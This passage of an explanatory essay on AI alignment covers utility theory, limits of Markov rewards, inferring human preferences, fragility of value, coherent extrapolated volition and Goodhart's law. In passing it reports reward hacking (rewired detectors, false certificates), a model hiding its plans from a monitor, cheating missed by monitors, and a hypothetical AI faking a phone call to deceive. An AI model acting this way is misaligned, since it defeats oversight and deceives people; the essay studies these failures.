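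Independence is why we average the utilities of a lottery's possible worlds. On the first function's scale, B is as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of E, and C is as good as a lottery with even odds of A and E. In a lottery with even odds of B and C, independence lets us replace each world with the lottery that is just as good, which leaves a 62.5% chance of A and a 37.5% chance of E. The utility is therefore 0.625, the average of B's 0.75 and C's 0.5.

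The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any constants a > 0 and b, and no other function does. So once we include lotteries, two rankings agree exactly when their utility functions match apart from scale and an added constant. Hubinger thought this exact match was nearly impossible to achieve.

A safety-minded designer might want to reject the continuity axiom. Suppose the company refuses any risk of E, however small, for any amount of cleaning. Then no mixture of A and E is as good as B, and no single number can represent E. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the utility of each outcome then needs two numbers. A system first compares how likely each option is to avoid E. If these probabilities are equal, it compares the second number, which measures ordinary benefits. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved more generally that dropping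 continuity turns utilities into lists of numbers compared in order of priority. The drawback is that almost any action might slightly change the risk of E, and a robot with such preferences would leave the whole office dirty to reduce that risk by one in a trillion.

### Rankings without strengths in today's training

Developers of language models often ask people only which of two answers is better, so the data show which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a choice between two models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other improves the style of answers on two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one. But if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

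They prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always pick the most preferred model. The same comparisons could come from a developer who cares mainly about the medical answer or from one who cares mainly about style. Training constantly makes trade-offs like this. In one ordinary run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of 100 test examples rose.

Common training methods estimate strength from how often people choose each answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many of them use, the probability that someone prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

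1 / (1 + e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where r is the reward. A larger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. Whitfill and Slocum object that people might almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The formula would then treat both improvements as equally large.

They instead ask people how much money an improvement is worth. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a 56% smaller squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Part of this gain is expected, because only the first model was trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts are more than noise. The people did not have to pay the amounts they named, and the method assumes that ten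 dollars is worth exactly ten times as much as one.

### From worlds to steps, outputs and models

Engineers cannot score a whole possible world during training, so they score something smaller or easier to observe. Each objective from the earlier sections leaves out something a utility function can include.

| Objective | What it scores | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | A whole world | – |
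| Reward function | One step | Value that depends on how the steps combine |
| Loss function | One output | What happens in the world because of the output |
| Test | A model | How much better one passing model is than another |

A loss function for sorting papers, for example, may give the same penalty for labelling a contract as rubbish and for labelling rubbish as a contract. The first mistake may destroy the contract, while the second leaves rubbish on a desk. A designer can weight the loss to reflect the typical consequences of each mistake, but the actual consequences also depend on what people do with the output.

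To get from worlds to models, we can give each policy π the average utility of the worlds it produces:

J(π) = Σ P(w | π) · u(w), summed over all worlds w

Here P(w | π) is the probability of world w if the system follows π. It depends on the environment, so the same utility function can rank two policies in opposite orders in different buildings. The average also ignores what a policy would do in situations that have no chance of arising. An owner may want a robot that would stop if asked, but if there is no chance that anyone will ask, an otherwise identical robot that would refuse gets the same score.

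A test preserves even less information. If the company accepts every robot with a score of at least 3 on the first function above, robots that bring about A or B pass, and robots that bring about C or E fail. We can turn a test of worlds back into a utility function by giving 1 to every world that passes and 0 to every world that fails. But the average of that function is the probability of passing, so maximising it leads to the endless checking in Bostrom's paperclip examples.

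Translating a utility function into a reward need not lose anything if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. A system with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward, so engineers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

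It also matters whose history the reward depends on. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals defined by what the agent observes from goals defined by what its designer observes, and the designer may observe more. A ranking that covers only what the robot's camera records cannot separate a clean floor from a dirty one hidden under a sheet the colour of the clean floor.

In the other direction, many different rewards express the same goal. Suppose engineers already have a good reward for the cleaning robot, but add a point for each piece of rubbish in the bin to help it learn faster. This brings back the bin-tipping trick from section 1. According to a result from 1999 that Abel and Ho discuss, the engineers can prevent this by also penalising lost progress. If Φ is the number of pieces in the bin and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the extra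 reward for each step should be

γ · Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The robot now loses about as much reward by tipping out a piece as it gains by binning it. Over an endless run, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the robot does, so they cannot change which policy is best.

### A small task that no reward can express

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, an idea now called the reward hypothesis. It is easy to confirm in one sense, because designers who already know which action they want in every situation can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes. But designers who know that much have little need to train a system to find those actions.

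In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. The first is a test in the sense of section 2. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their simplest example has two states and two actions.

In terms of the cleaning robot, imagine that it goes back and forth between two rooms, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner wants it to use one tool in the first room and the other tool in the second, so that both wear out evenly, and doesn't care which goes where. Let V(vacuum, mop) be the total reward for vacuuming the first room and mopping the second. This total is a contribution from the first room plus a contribution from the second, so for any Markov reward

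V(vacuum, mop) + V(mop, vacuum) = V(vacuum, vacuum) + V(mop, mop)

The owner wants both policies on the left to score higher than both on the right, which would make the left side larger. But the two sides are always equal, so no such reward exists, whatever the discount factor or the way the robot moves between the rooms.

The obstacle is the robot's lack of memory. If its current state included the tool it used last, the engineers could reward it for switching. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can pick out any set of policies of this kind. Here the engineers could give one reward for vacuuming and another for mopping, and accept only policies that earn some of both.

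Such tasks are not rare in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient way to find a reward if there is one. For a known environment, a program can calculate how often each policy takes each action in each state. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

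Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. The designer may therefore need to know where the system will operate before choosing the reward.

### The conditions for a reward to be enough

Bowling and colleagues found exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express, given their interpretation of the reward hypothesis. The preferences have to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

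u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, this becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

So the utility of a history is a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The converse also holds, because subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives back the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language from section 3.

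Under the fifth axiom, a first step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse which one is better. The owner who wants both tools to wear evenly breaks this axiom, because they want the second room mopped if the first was vacuumed, and vacuumed if the first was mopped.

Goals with constraints can violate independence, one of the earlier axioms. Suppose an owner wants the office as clean as possible, provided that the average noise is at most 50 units. A loud plan has a cleanliness of 10 and a noise of 60, and a moderate plan has a cleanliness of 5 and a noise of 50. The owner prefers the moderate plan because the loud one breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed equally with one that does nothing and has a noise of 30, the loud mixture has an average noise of 45 and a cleanliness of 5, while the moderate mixture has a noise of 40 and a cleanliness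 of 2.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owner now prefers the loud one. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show this violation.

The theorem doesn't settle whether this counts against the reward or the goal. Someone who regards the axioms as part of being rational can conclude that the owner should set a penalty for noise instead of a limit on its average, but others may find the limit reasonable and conclude that one reward is not enough.

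Independence also conflicts with many training methods, which give the system a bonus for choosing actions at random to encourage it to explore. If mopping and vacuuming are equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than either, but the bonus makes the coin toss better. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own random choices.

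### Several goals, risk, and staying able to go back

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine three kinds of task that designers might well want. In the first, a system has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

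Suppose a robot cleans two offices and its owner cares about whichever ends up dirtier. Spending all its time on one office gives cleanliness scores of 10 and 0, and dividing its time at random gives 5 and 5. The owner prefers dividing the time, since the lower score is then 5 instead of 0. But under any weighted sum of the scores, dividing the time ranks halfway between cleaning only the first office and cleaning only the second, so it cannot beat both. Strict priorities and minimum standards have the same problem, except in trivial cases.

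The second kind of task involves risk. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. A utility function can express this caution by making the second million worth less than the first. Skalse and Abate prove that designers cannot do the same by adjusting a Markov reward. If two such rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The ranking of histories therefore fixes the system's attitude to risk, whereas the two earlier utility functions ranked the five worlds identically but evaluated the update differently.

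Whether a cautious person should gamble may depend on how much they have won so far, but a Markov reward cannot take past winnings into account. Bowling and colleagues point out that including more of the history in the state can solve this problem. In environments where many histories are impossible, a suitable reward may exist even without this change, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

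The third kind concerns what a system could do, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start". A reward depends on what actually happens, so the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible and penalise all the others. Skalse and Abate prove that this works in any one known environment, but that no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, since a change such as a new one-way door alters the list. They say such instructions are natural in research on avoiding harmful side effects.

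They judge a reward by how it ranks all policies, not only by which one it ranks first, because training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy. If a reward only has to rank a chosen policy first, one exists for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The limits also matter less when a reward covers more than one step. The reward models that Whitfill and Slocum discuss score a complete answer to a prompt, so the score can reflect how the answer's parts fit together, but not what the reader does next.

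A simpler reason a reward model can fail is that its formula is too restrictive. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses models that calculate the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Earlier work found that even an optimally trained model of this kind can give answer b a higher reward than answer a when everyone prefers a. Training minimises the total disagreement over all pairs of answers, and the weights that do this best can still rank a unanimous pair in the wrong order.

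Designers could switch to a more expressive kind of objective, but Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) found no ideal replacement in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared 17 ways to state an objective, from Markov rewards to a direct ranking of all policies. A direct ranking can express everything the others can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive kinds in general. Several of the more practical kinds can each express tasks that the others cannot. Specialised training methods exist for some tasks that involve several goals or aversion to risk. But many methods that learn a reward from people rely on the assumption that a Markov reward can express what those people want, and where it cannot, more data will not correct the problem.

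## Can what people want be written down as a utility function?

So far we have assumed that the cleaning robot's owner has a complete ranking of possible worlds and that the engineers only need to express it in a suitable form. Real owners have not written down such a ranking, and there are several reasons to doubt that anyone could.

### Values with many parts

The simplest reason it may be hard to write down what people want is that the utility function would be very long. The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. In *Complexity of value*, an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky claims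 that if an AI had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people, its utility function would have high algorithmic complexity and so would have to contain a large amount of data.

His evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. The list is long, and most items seem to have no short definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the claim definitively without first settling what makes something valuable.

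Complexity alone would not be so bad if a rough copy of our values produced a roughly good world. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile*, a post from 2009, that it would not. He imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but does not care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
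- A mind that does not value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this one is possible.

LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* compares specifying human values to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

Whether values behave like phone numbers depends on how their parts combine. Suppose, as in a toy model from *On the fragility of values*, that a good world has a hundred valued components. An AI has 100 units of effort, and the level of each component equals the effort spent on it. If a world is only as good as its lowest component, the best plan spends one unit on each and scores 1. An AI whose designers forgot autonomy spends everything on the other 99 components, which leaves autonomy at zero, so the world scores 0. But if the value of a world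 is the sum of the square roots of its components, the best plan scores 100 and the plan that ignores autonomy still scores about 99.5.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. His three cases make that plausible, but they don't show how many of our other values are like boredom and how many could be left out with only a small loss.

The toy model also shows that adding something is safer than leaving something out. Let U be the correct utility function and W an irrelevant extra that is always between 0 and 1. If an AI picks the world x with the highest U + W, and the best world by U alone is x*, then

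U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(x*) + W(x*), so U(x) ≥ U(x*) − 1

The addition can reduce U by at most one unit, which hardly matters if good worlds score in the thousands. The post concludes that values are fragile while somebody is defining them but fairly robust afterwards.

A commenter on the post objected that the world can be full of something nobody is maximising, such as carbon dioxide, so an AI might produce things we value because they are useful for its other goals. When Yudkowsky presented his argument again in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), another reader made a similar point, saying that efficient optimisers do show something like boredom because they have to explore. *Value is Fragile* already responds to this by arguing that people want novelty even when it doesn't lead to anything better, while most possible optimisers would explore only as long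 as it was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found.

The argument is more convincing against short lists of principles than against the possibility of a solution. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if programmers transferred only ten of, say, 245 human drives to an AI. He expected the AI to override the other 235, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. But *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, the short version of the 2011 paper, calls the problem solvable and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail.

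### What counts as a diamond

Suppose the designers avoid this complexity and just want as much diamond in the universe as possible. Diamond has a short definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose also that the AI models the world as atoms, and that its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms with the right bonds. The AI then learns more physics and replaces this model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model is labeled "carbon atom", so the utility function counts no diamond in any possible world, and the AI has no reason to prefer one world to another. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains.

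A chemist would fix this by identifying carbon atoms as those with six protons. But the new model also distinguishes carbon-12, which is stable, from carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen. The old utility function does not specify whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because the old model could not distinguish the two isotopes.

De Blanc proposed a way to carry utilities over automatically between models with finitely many states. The AI looks for the closest match between the two models, so that the same action leads to corresponding results in both. Each new state s then gets an average of the old utilities:

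U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over all old states t

Here φ(t | s) is the weight with which the new state s corresponds to the old state t. If a newly discovered crystal corresponds to "diamond" with weight 0.9 and to "no diamond" with weight 0.1, and these had utilities of 1 and 0, the crystal gets a utility of 0.9. The utility function can therefore still assign values to states in the new model. However, this method matches states by how they behave, and the designers may care about a difference that has no effect on behaviour in the old model.

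The problem arises even without new discoveries. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values are about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. Someone who keeps a diamond in a safe wants it to be there even when the door is shut, and would not be satisfied with a convincing photograph. To give an AI this goal, designers have to find the part of the AI's model that corresponds to "diamond" in theirs. Labelled examples may not be enough, since several parts of the AI's model can fit all of them.

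| What the AI treats as "diamond" | What it might produce |
|---|---|
| Carbon atoms each bonded to four others | Diamond |
| Clear stones that scratch glass | Another hard crystal that is easier to make |
| Stones that a jeweller certifies | False certificates |
| Whatever sets off the diamond detector | A rewired detector |

A person's model of the world can also contain things that do not exist. If someone wants their ancestors' spirits to be at peace and there are no spirits, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to that wish, so somebody has to decide what would honour it.

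Still, people could recognize diamonds even after several revolutions in physics. This suggests that someone who already knows what a goal was for can often translate it into a new model. The difficulty is getting a machine to translate it as we would.

### Behaviour without a theory of mistakes

It is difficult for a machine to learn what people want just by watching what they choose, without being given a definition. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives an example. Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and picks that one, but the diamond is in box B. In an important sense, Fred wanted box B. Yet someone who sees only his choice could equally well conclude that he wanted an empty box and knew where to find it.

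Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this kind of ambiguity into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which results from a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included):

p(R) = π

An observer who knows π completely still has to work out p and R. For any planner p, define its negation −p as the planner that does with each reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

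(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants R and pursues it well therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible. A third explanation is that the person wants nothing and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.

These explanations sound absurd, so one might hope to exclude them by preferring the simplest account of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work. Write K for algorithmic complexity. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so any pair that explains the behaviour contains a description of the policy:

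K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c₁

The explanation on which the person wants nothing needs only the policy and a few extra lines:

K(planner that always produces π, zero reward) ≤ K(π) + c₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the programming language, not on the person. The true explanation can therefore be at most c₁ + c₂ shorter than the empty one, and it may well be longer, because it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. More data about what people do would not help, since the observer in the proof already knows the whole policy.

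An assumption about people's mistakes does help. The Bradley–Terry formula from section 5 assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not, which rules out the negated planner. But this assumption can be false. The people who judged OpenAI's simulated hand in section 3 all made the same mistake because the camera angle misled them. Asking people what they want also requires assumptions. If Fred says "I was hoping for the diamond", his words are one more piece of behaviour, and they count as evidence only if we assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Under the theorem, we can still learn preferences from people, but only by making assumptions that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

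### Wants that do not form a ranking

Even a perfect observer might not find a person's utility function, because people may not have one. Yudkowsky, who relies on utility functions in much of his work, writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that human psychology is not based on them.

Some preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone cannot decide between a job as a nurse and a job as a carpenter. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the nursing job would make her prefer it. If she still cannot decide, she has no view on how the jobs compare, but any single utility function must rank one above the other or rate them equal. Designers could represent this incompleteness by using several utility functions and treating one world as better than another only when all of them agree. The AI would then need a separate rule for choosing when they disagree.

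Other preferences are inconsistent. Yudkowsky describes a person who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a moral reason for it. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow that hatred. A utility function based on Fred's present wish and one based on his wish to be a better person give opposite answers about whether he should kill Steve, and his behaviour does not determine which is correct.

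To add up the utilities of people who want different things, somebody has to decide how much one person's wishes weigh against another's, and people's choices don't contain that information. Suppose an office manager gives clear desks a utility of 1 and untouched papers a utility of 0, while a clerk does the reverse. The two options tie. But as section 5 explained, a person's utilities mean the same thing after we multiply them all by ten. If we multiply the clerk's by ten, untouched papers win by 10 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind.

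Someone can still write a utility function for a group of people, but that person will have to settle questions that the group has not settled.

### Do language models already have the answer?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made the problem much easier than researchers at MIRI once suggested. He distinguished specifying a function that judges outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person from building an AI that tries to maximise that function, and claimed only that the first task was nearly done. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He expected that anyone would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

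Barnett distinguishes this from an AI that merely understands human values, because such an AI might lie about them or stay silent. He argues that people can get the judgements out of the model and use them.

If Barnett is right, several of the earlier arguments are somewhat weaker. Nobody has to write out a complex value system by hand if a model can learn it from text, and Barnett thinks the complexity of value shows little more than that writing it out by hand is hard. A model trained on human writing also learns to use the word "diamond" much as people do. The same writing is full of remarks about somebody picking the wrong box, so the model can learn what people assume about mistakes. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it relies on the assumption that writers mostly mean what they write.

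Part of the dispute was about what MIRI had expected. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at such tasks. He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for that understanding to help. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language skills so early.

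Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find human judgements hard to predict. He argued that the complexity of our values matters because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences and have no reliable way to put anything there. He compared progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but do not address the main difficulty. Barnett answered that he had explicitly avoided the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

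Another commenter, trying to identify the remaining disagreement, suggested that designers may now have much less to put into the AI. Human values may be a long message, but "ask GPT what's good" is a short one. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A third commenter replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

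Bensinger explained why a system that knows our values might not act on them. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that is wrong about chemistry will make bad predictions, probably in other subjects too. Reality doesn't correct wrong preferences in the same way. Suppose designers train an AI to make diamonds, but its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds will help it do this later, it makes as many diamonds as an AI that wants to make them, so training does not favour either one. The commenter 1a3orn disagreed, because developers control the training and can penalise wrong preferences as heavily as wrong beliefs. The feedback also gets finer as a system improves. A model that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions, such as lying to Nazis.

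The pi example is a failure of inner alignment, so it does not refute Barnett's claim about the first task. Soares challenged that claim directly. He agreed that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at answering moral questions, but said the hard part had always been to find something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it. He does not think ordinary people can state that directly either. Another commenter gave an example of the danger using the mother in the burning building from section 2. A very capable AI might realise that it only has to tell her son that she is fine, and simulate a phone call from her to keep him happy.

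Image generators show the same difference between judging and optimising. They draw convincing faces because they imitate typical ones. A program that instead searches for the picture that a face detector scores highest can produce something nobody would call a face, even if the detector works well on photographs.

Evidence since 2023 supports both Barnett and Soares. In Anthropic's experiment with advice on ethical dilemmas (section 3), the training worked well only when Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit a set of written principles. So a model's grasp of written values can already help shape another model's behaviour.

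Models do worse as judges when outputs are selected for their approval. Section 3 gave two examples, the reward model that favoured goblins and the monitor that a model learned to hide its plans from. Even without such selection, the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed much more of the cheating in large projects than in short programs.

These were narrow judges of text and code, and better ones may have fewer faults. But people fail in similar ways, as they did with the simulated hand. A model could therefore meet Barnett's standard of being about as good as a human and still fall short of what Soares requires. Barnett considers Soares's requirement unreasonable, and points out that the son in Yudkowsky's story about the burning building could easily make the relevant judgements himself. That is a good objection to the story as an illustration, but it does not show that a human-level judge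 is safe to optimise against. Barnett's standard may be enough for a system that carries out ordinary requests without searching for extreme solutions.

### Specifying a procedure instead

Soares thinks the best answer to the first task is probably indirect. Designers would describe a procedure for finding out what is good. Such a description could be much shorter than the ranking the procedure produces, just as "the winner of the next election" is shorter than a biography of the winner.

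The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. He defines it as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were, after growing up further together. An AI would begin with detailed knowledge of people's minds and work out how their wishes would change:

- **Knowing more:** Fred asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew that the diamond was there.
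- **Thinking faster:** someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- **Being who we wish we were:** Fred would drop his plan to kill Steve if he lost the hatred he already disapproves of.
- **Growing up together:** the AI also models how people would influence each other, because nobody forms their values alone in a cell.

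The AI then looks for wishes that agree. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky calls the inconsistency in someone's wishes "muddle", the unpredictability of their future wishes "spread", and the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person today "distance". All three count against acting, and they count more against making something happen than against preventing it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

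The procedure is only a starting point and can replace itself with whatever procedure people would prefer. If their extrapolated wish is to have no AI of this kind, it shuts down. Yudkowsky considers this its main advantage over any fixed list of principles, whose proponents rarely ask what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones.

The proposal addresses each of the earlier problems, but often by assuming that the AI can solve it. To work out what Fred would want if he knew more, the AI has to separate his wants from his beliefs and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved it cannot do from behaviour alone. Yudkowsky would let it read Fred's brain, but it would still need a rule for deciding which processes in the brain are wants. In the paper, he describes the step that turns knowledge of Fred into his extrapolated wish only as "something complicated", and he admits that the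 problems he is still working on may be impossible or ill-defined. *So You Want to Save the World* also asks whether the idea is coherent, given how confused human values are.

People's extrapolated wishes might also fail to agree. In that case Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely, but the AI would still have no goal. The procedure doesn't completely remove the programmers' influence either. He allows that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and that each final definition might be acceptable by its own standards. People would then have to live with the results of a choice that a few programmers made at the start.

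Another worry is that Fred might reject the result. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping Fred as a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a powerful AI, because letting Fred make a fatal wish could be as bad as shooting him. But an AI that overrules Fred for his own good is acceptable only if its extrapolation is right, and Fred has no way to check it.

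Instead of writing down what we want, we could ask a language model what wiser versions of ourselves would want. One commenter on Barnett's post objected that somebody would still have to explain what "wiser" means in cases that have never existed, which is the original problem again. Soares adds that a model probably gets small things wrong about how people reflect, and that these errors could grow into large differences in its final recommendations. He would rather have the procedure consult careful people.

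People also disagree about whether an AI needs anything this ambitious. Barnett reads coherent extrapolated volition as a hope for a world that has solved the rest of alignment, and he quotes a later statement by Yudkowsky in support. In it, Yudkowsky says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that with current techniques, people are not on course to meet even the very low standard of building an AI that is not almost certain to kill everyone. He is not referring to the difficulty of matching human values exactly.

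## How wrong can an objective be before optimising it does harm?

Even if people's wants formed a perfect ranking, an objective that developers write by hand or learn from data would differ from it somewhere. Some of these errors hardly matter, while others ruin the result once a search is strong enough to find them. The average size of the errors is a poor guide to the harm, which depends more on where the largest errors are and how strongly the search selects for high scores.

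### Four ways for a good measure to fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified in 2018. To compare them, suppose a company wants helpful answers from a chatbot and scores each answer by its length, because the longer answers in its records were usually more helpful.

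Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Some answers are long because they are thorough and others because they ramble. The longest of a hundred answers is probably both, so it is less helpful than its length suggests, though still better than average. Extremal Goodhart happens when the search goes beyond the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Data on answers of 50 to 500 words doesn't show how helpful a 20,000-word answer would be, and that answer would be too long for most readers to finish.

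In causal Goodhart, length and helpfulness are correlated only because they share a cause, such as how much the writer knows. Padding an answer adds no knowledge, so it raises the score without improving the answer. Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody who knows the measure and has a different goal. If the company lets outsiders submit answers, an advertiser can pad an advert until it gets the highest score.

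Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate extremal and causal Goodhart. They report that models optimised against a reward model have produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, because designers can estimate the noise and allow for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

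### Keeping the best of n

A simple model shows how much the noise matters. Each candidate has a true value V and an error X, and the search sees only their sum:

U = V + X

The search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest U. Measure V and X from their averages, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. A candidate with a proxy score of u then has an average true value of

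u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in the proxy is real, no matter how many candidates the search compares. The company gets a smaller improvement than the score indicates, but a stronger search still gives it a better answer.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average, but height is not, since nobody is even ten times as tall as average. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one, which follows a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. True values are normal in both cases, and every variance is 1.

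| Candidates compared | Normal error: proxy score of the winner | Normal error: true value | Heavy-tailed error: proxy score of the winner | Heavy-tailed error: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With ten candidates, the two cases look alike. With a million, the heavy-tailed proxy reaches 81, while the true value falls back almost to the average. A score that high nearly always comes from one enormous error. Because the error is independent of the true value, picking the candidate with the largest error is much like picking one at random.

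*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns for a test that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises, assuming that the true value V and the error X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average for all candidates. If instead the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

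### When the error depends on the true value

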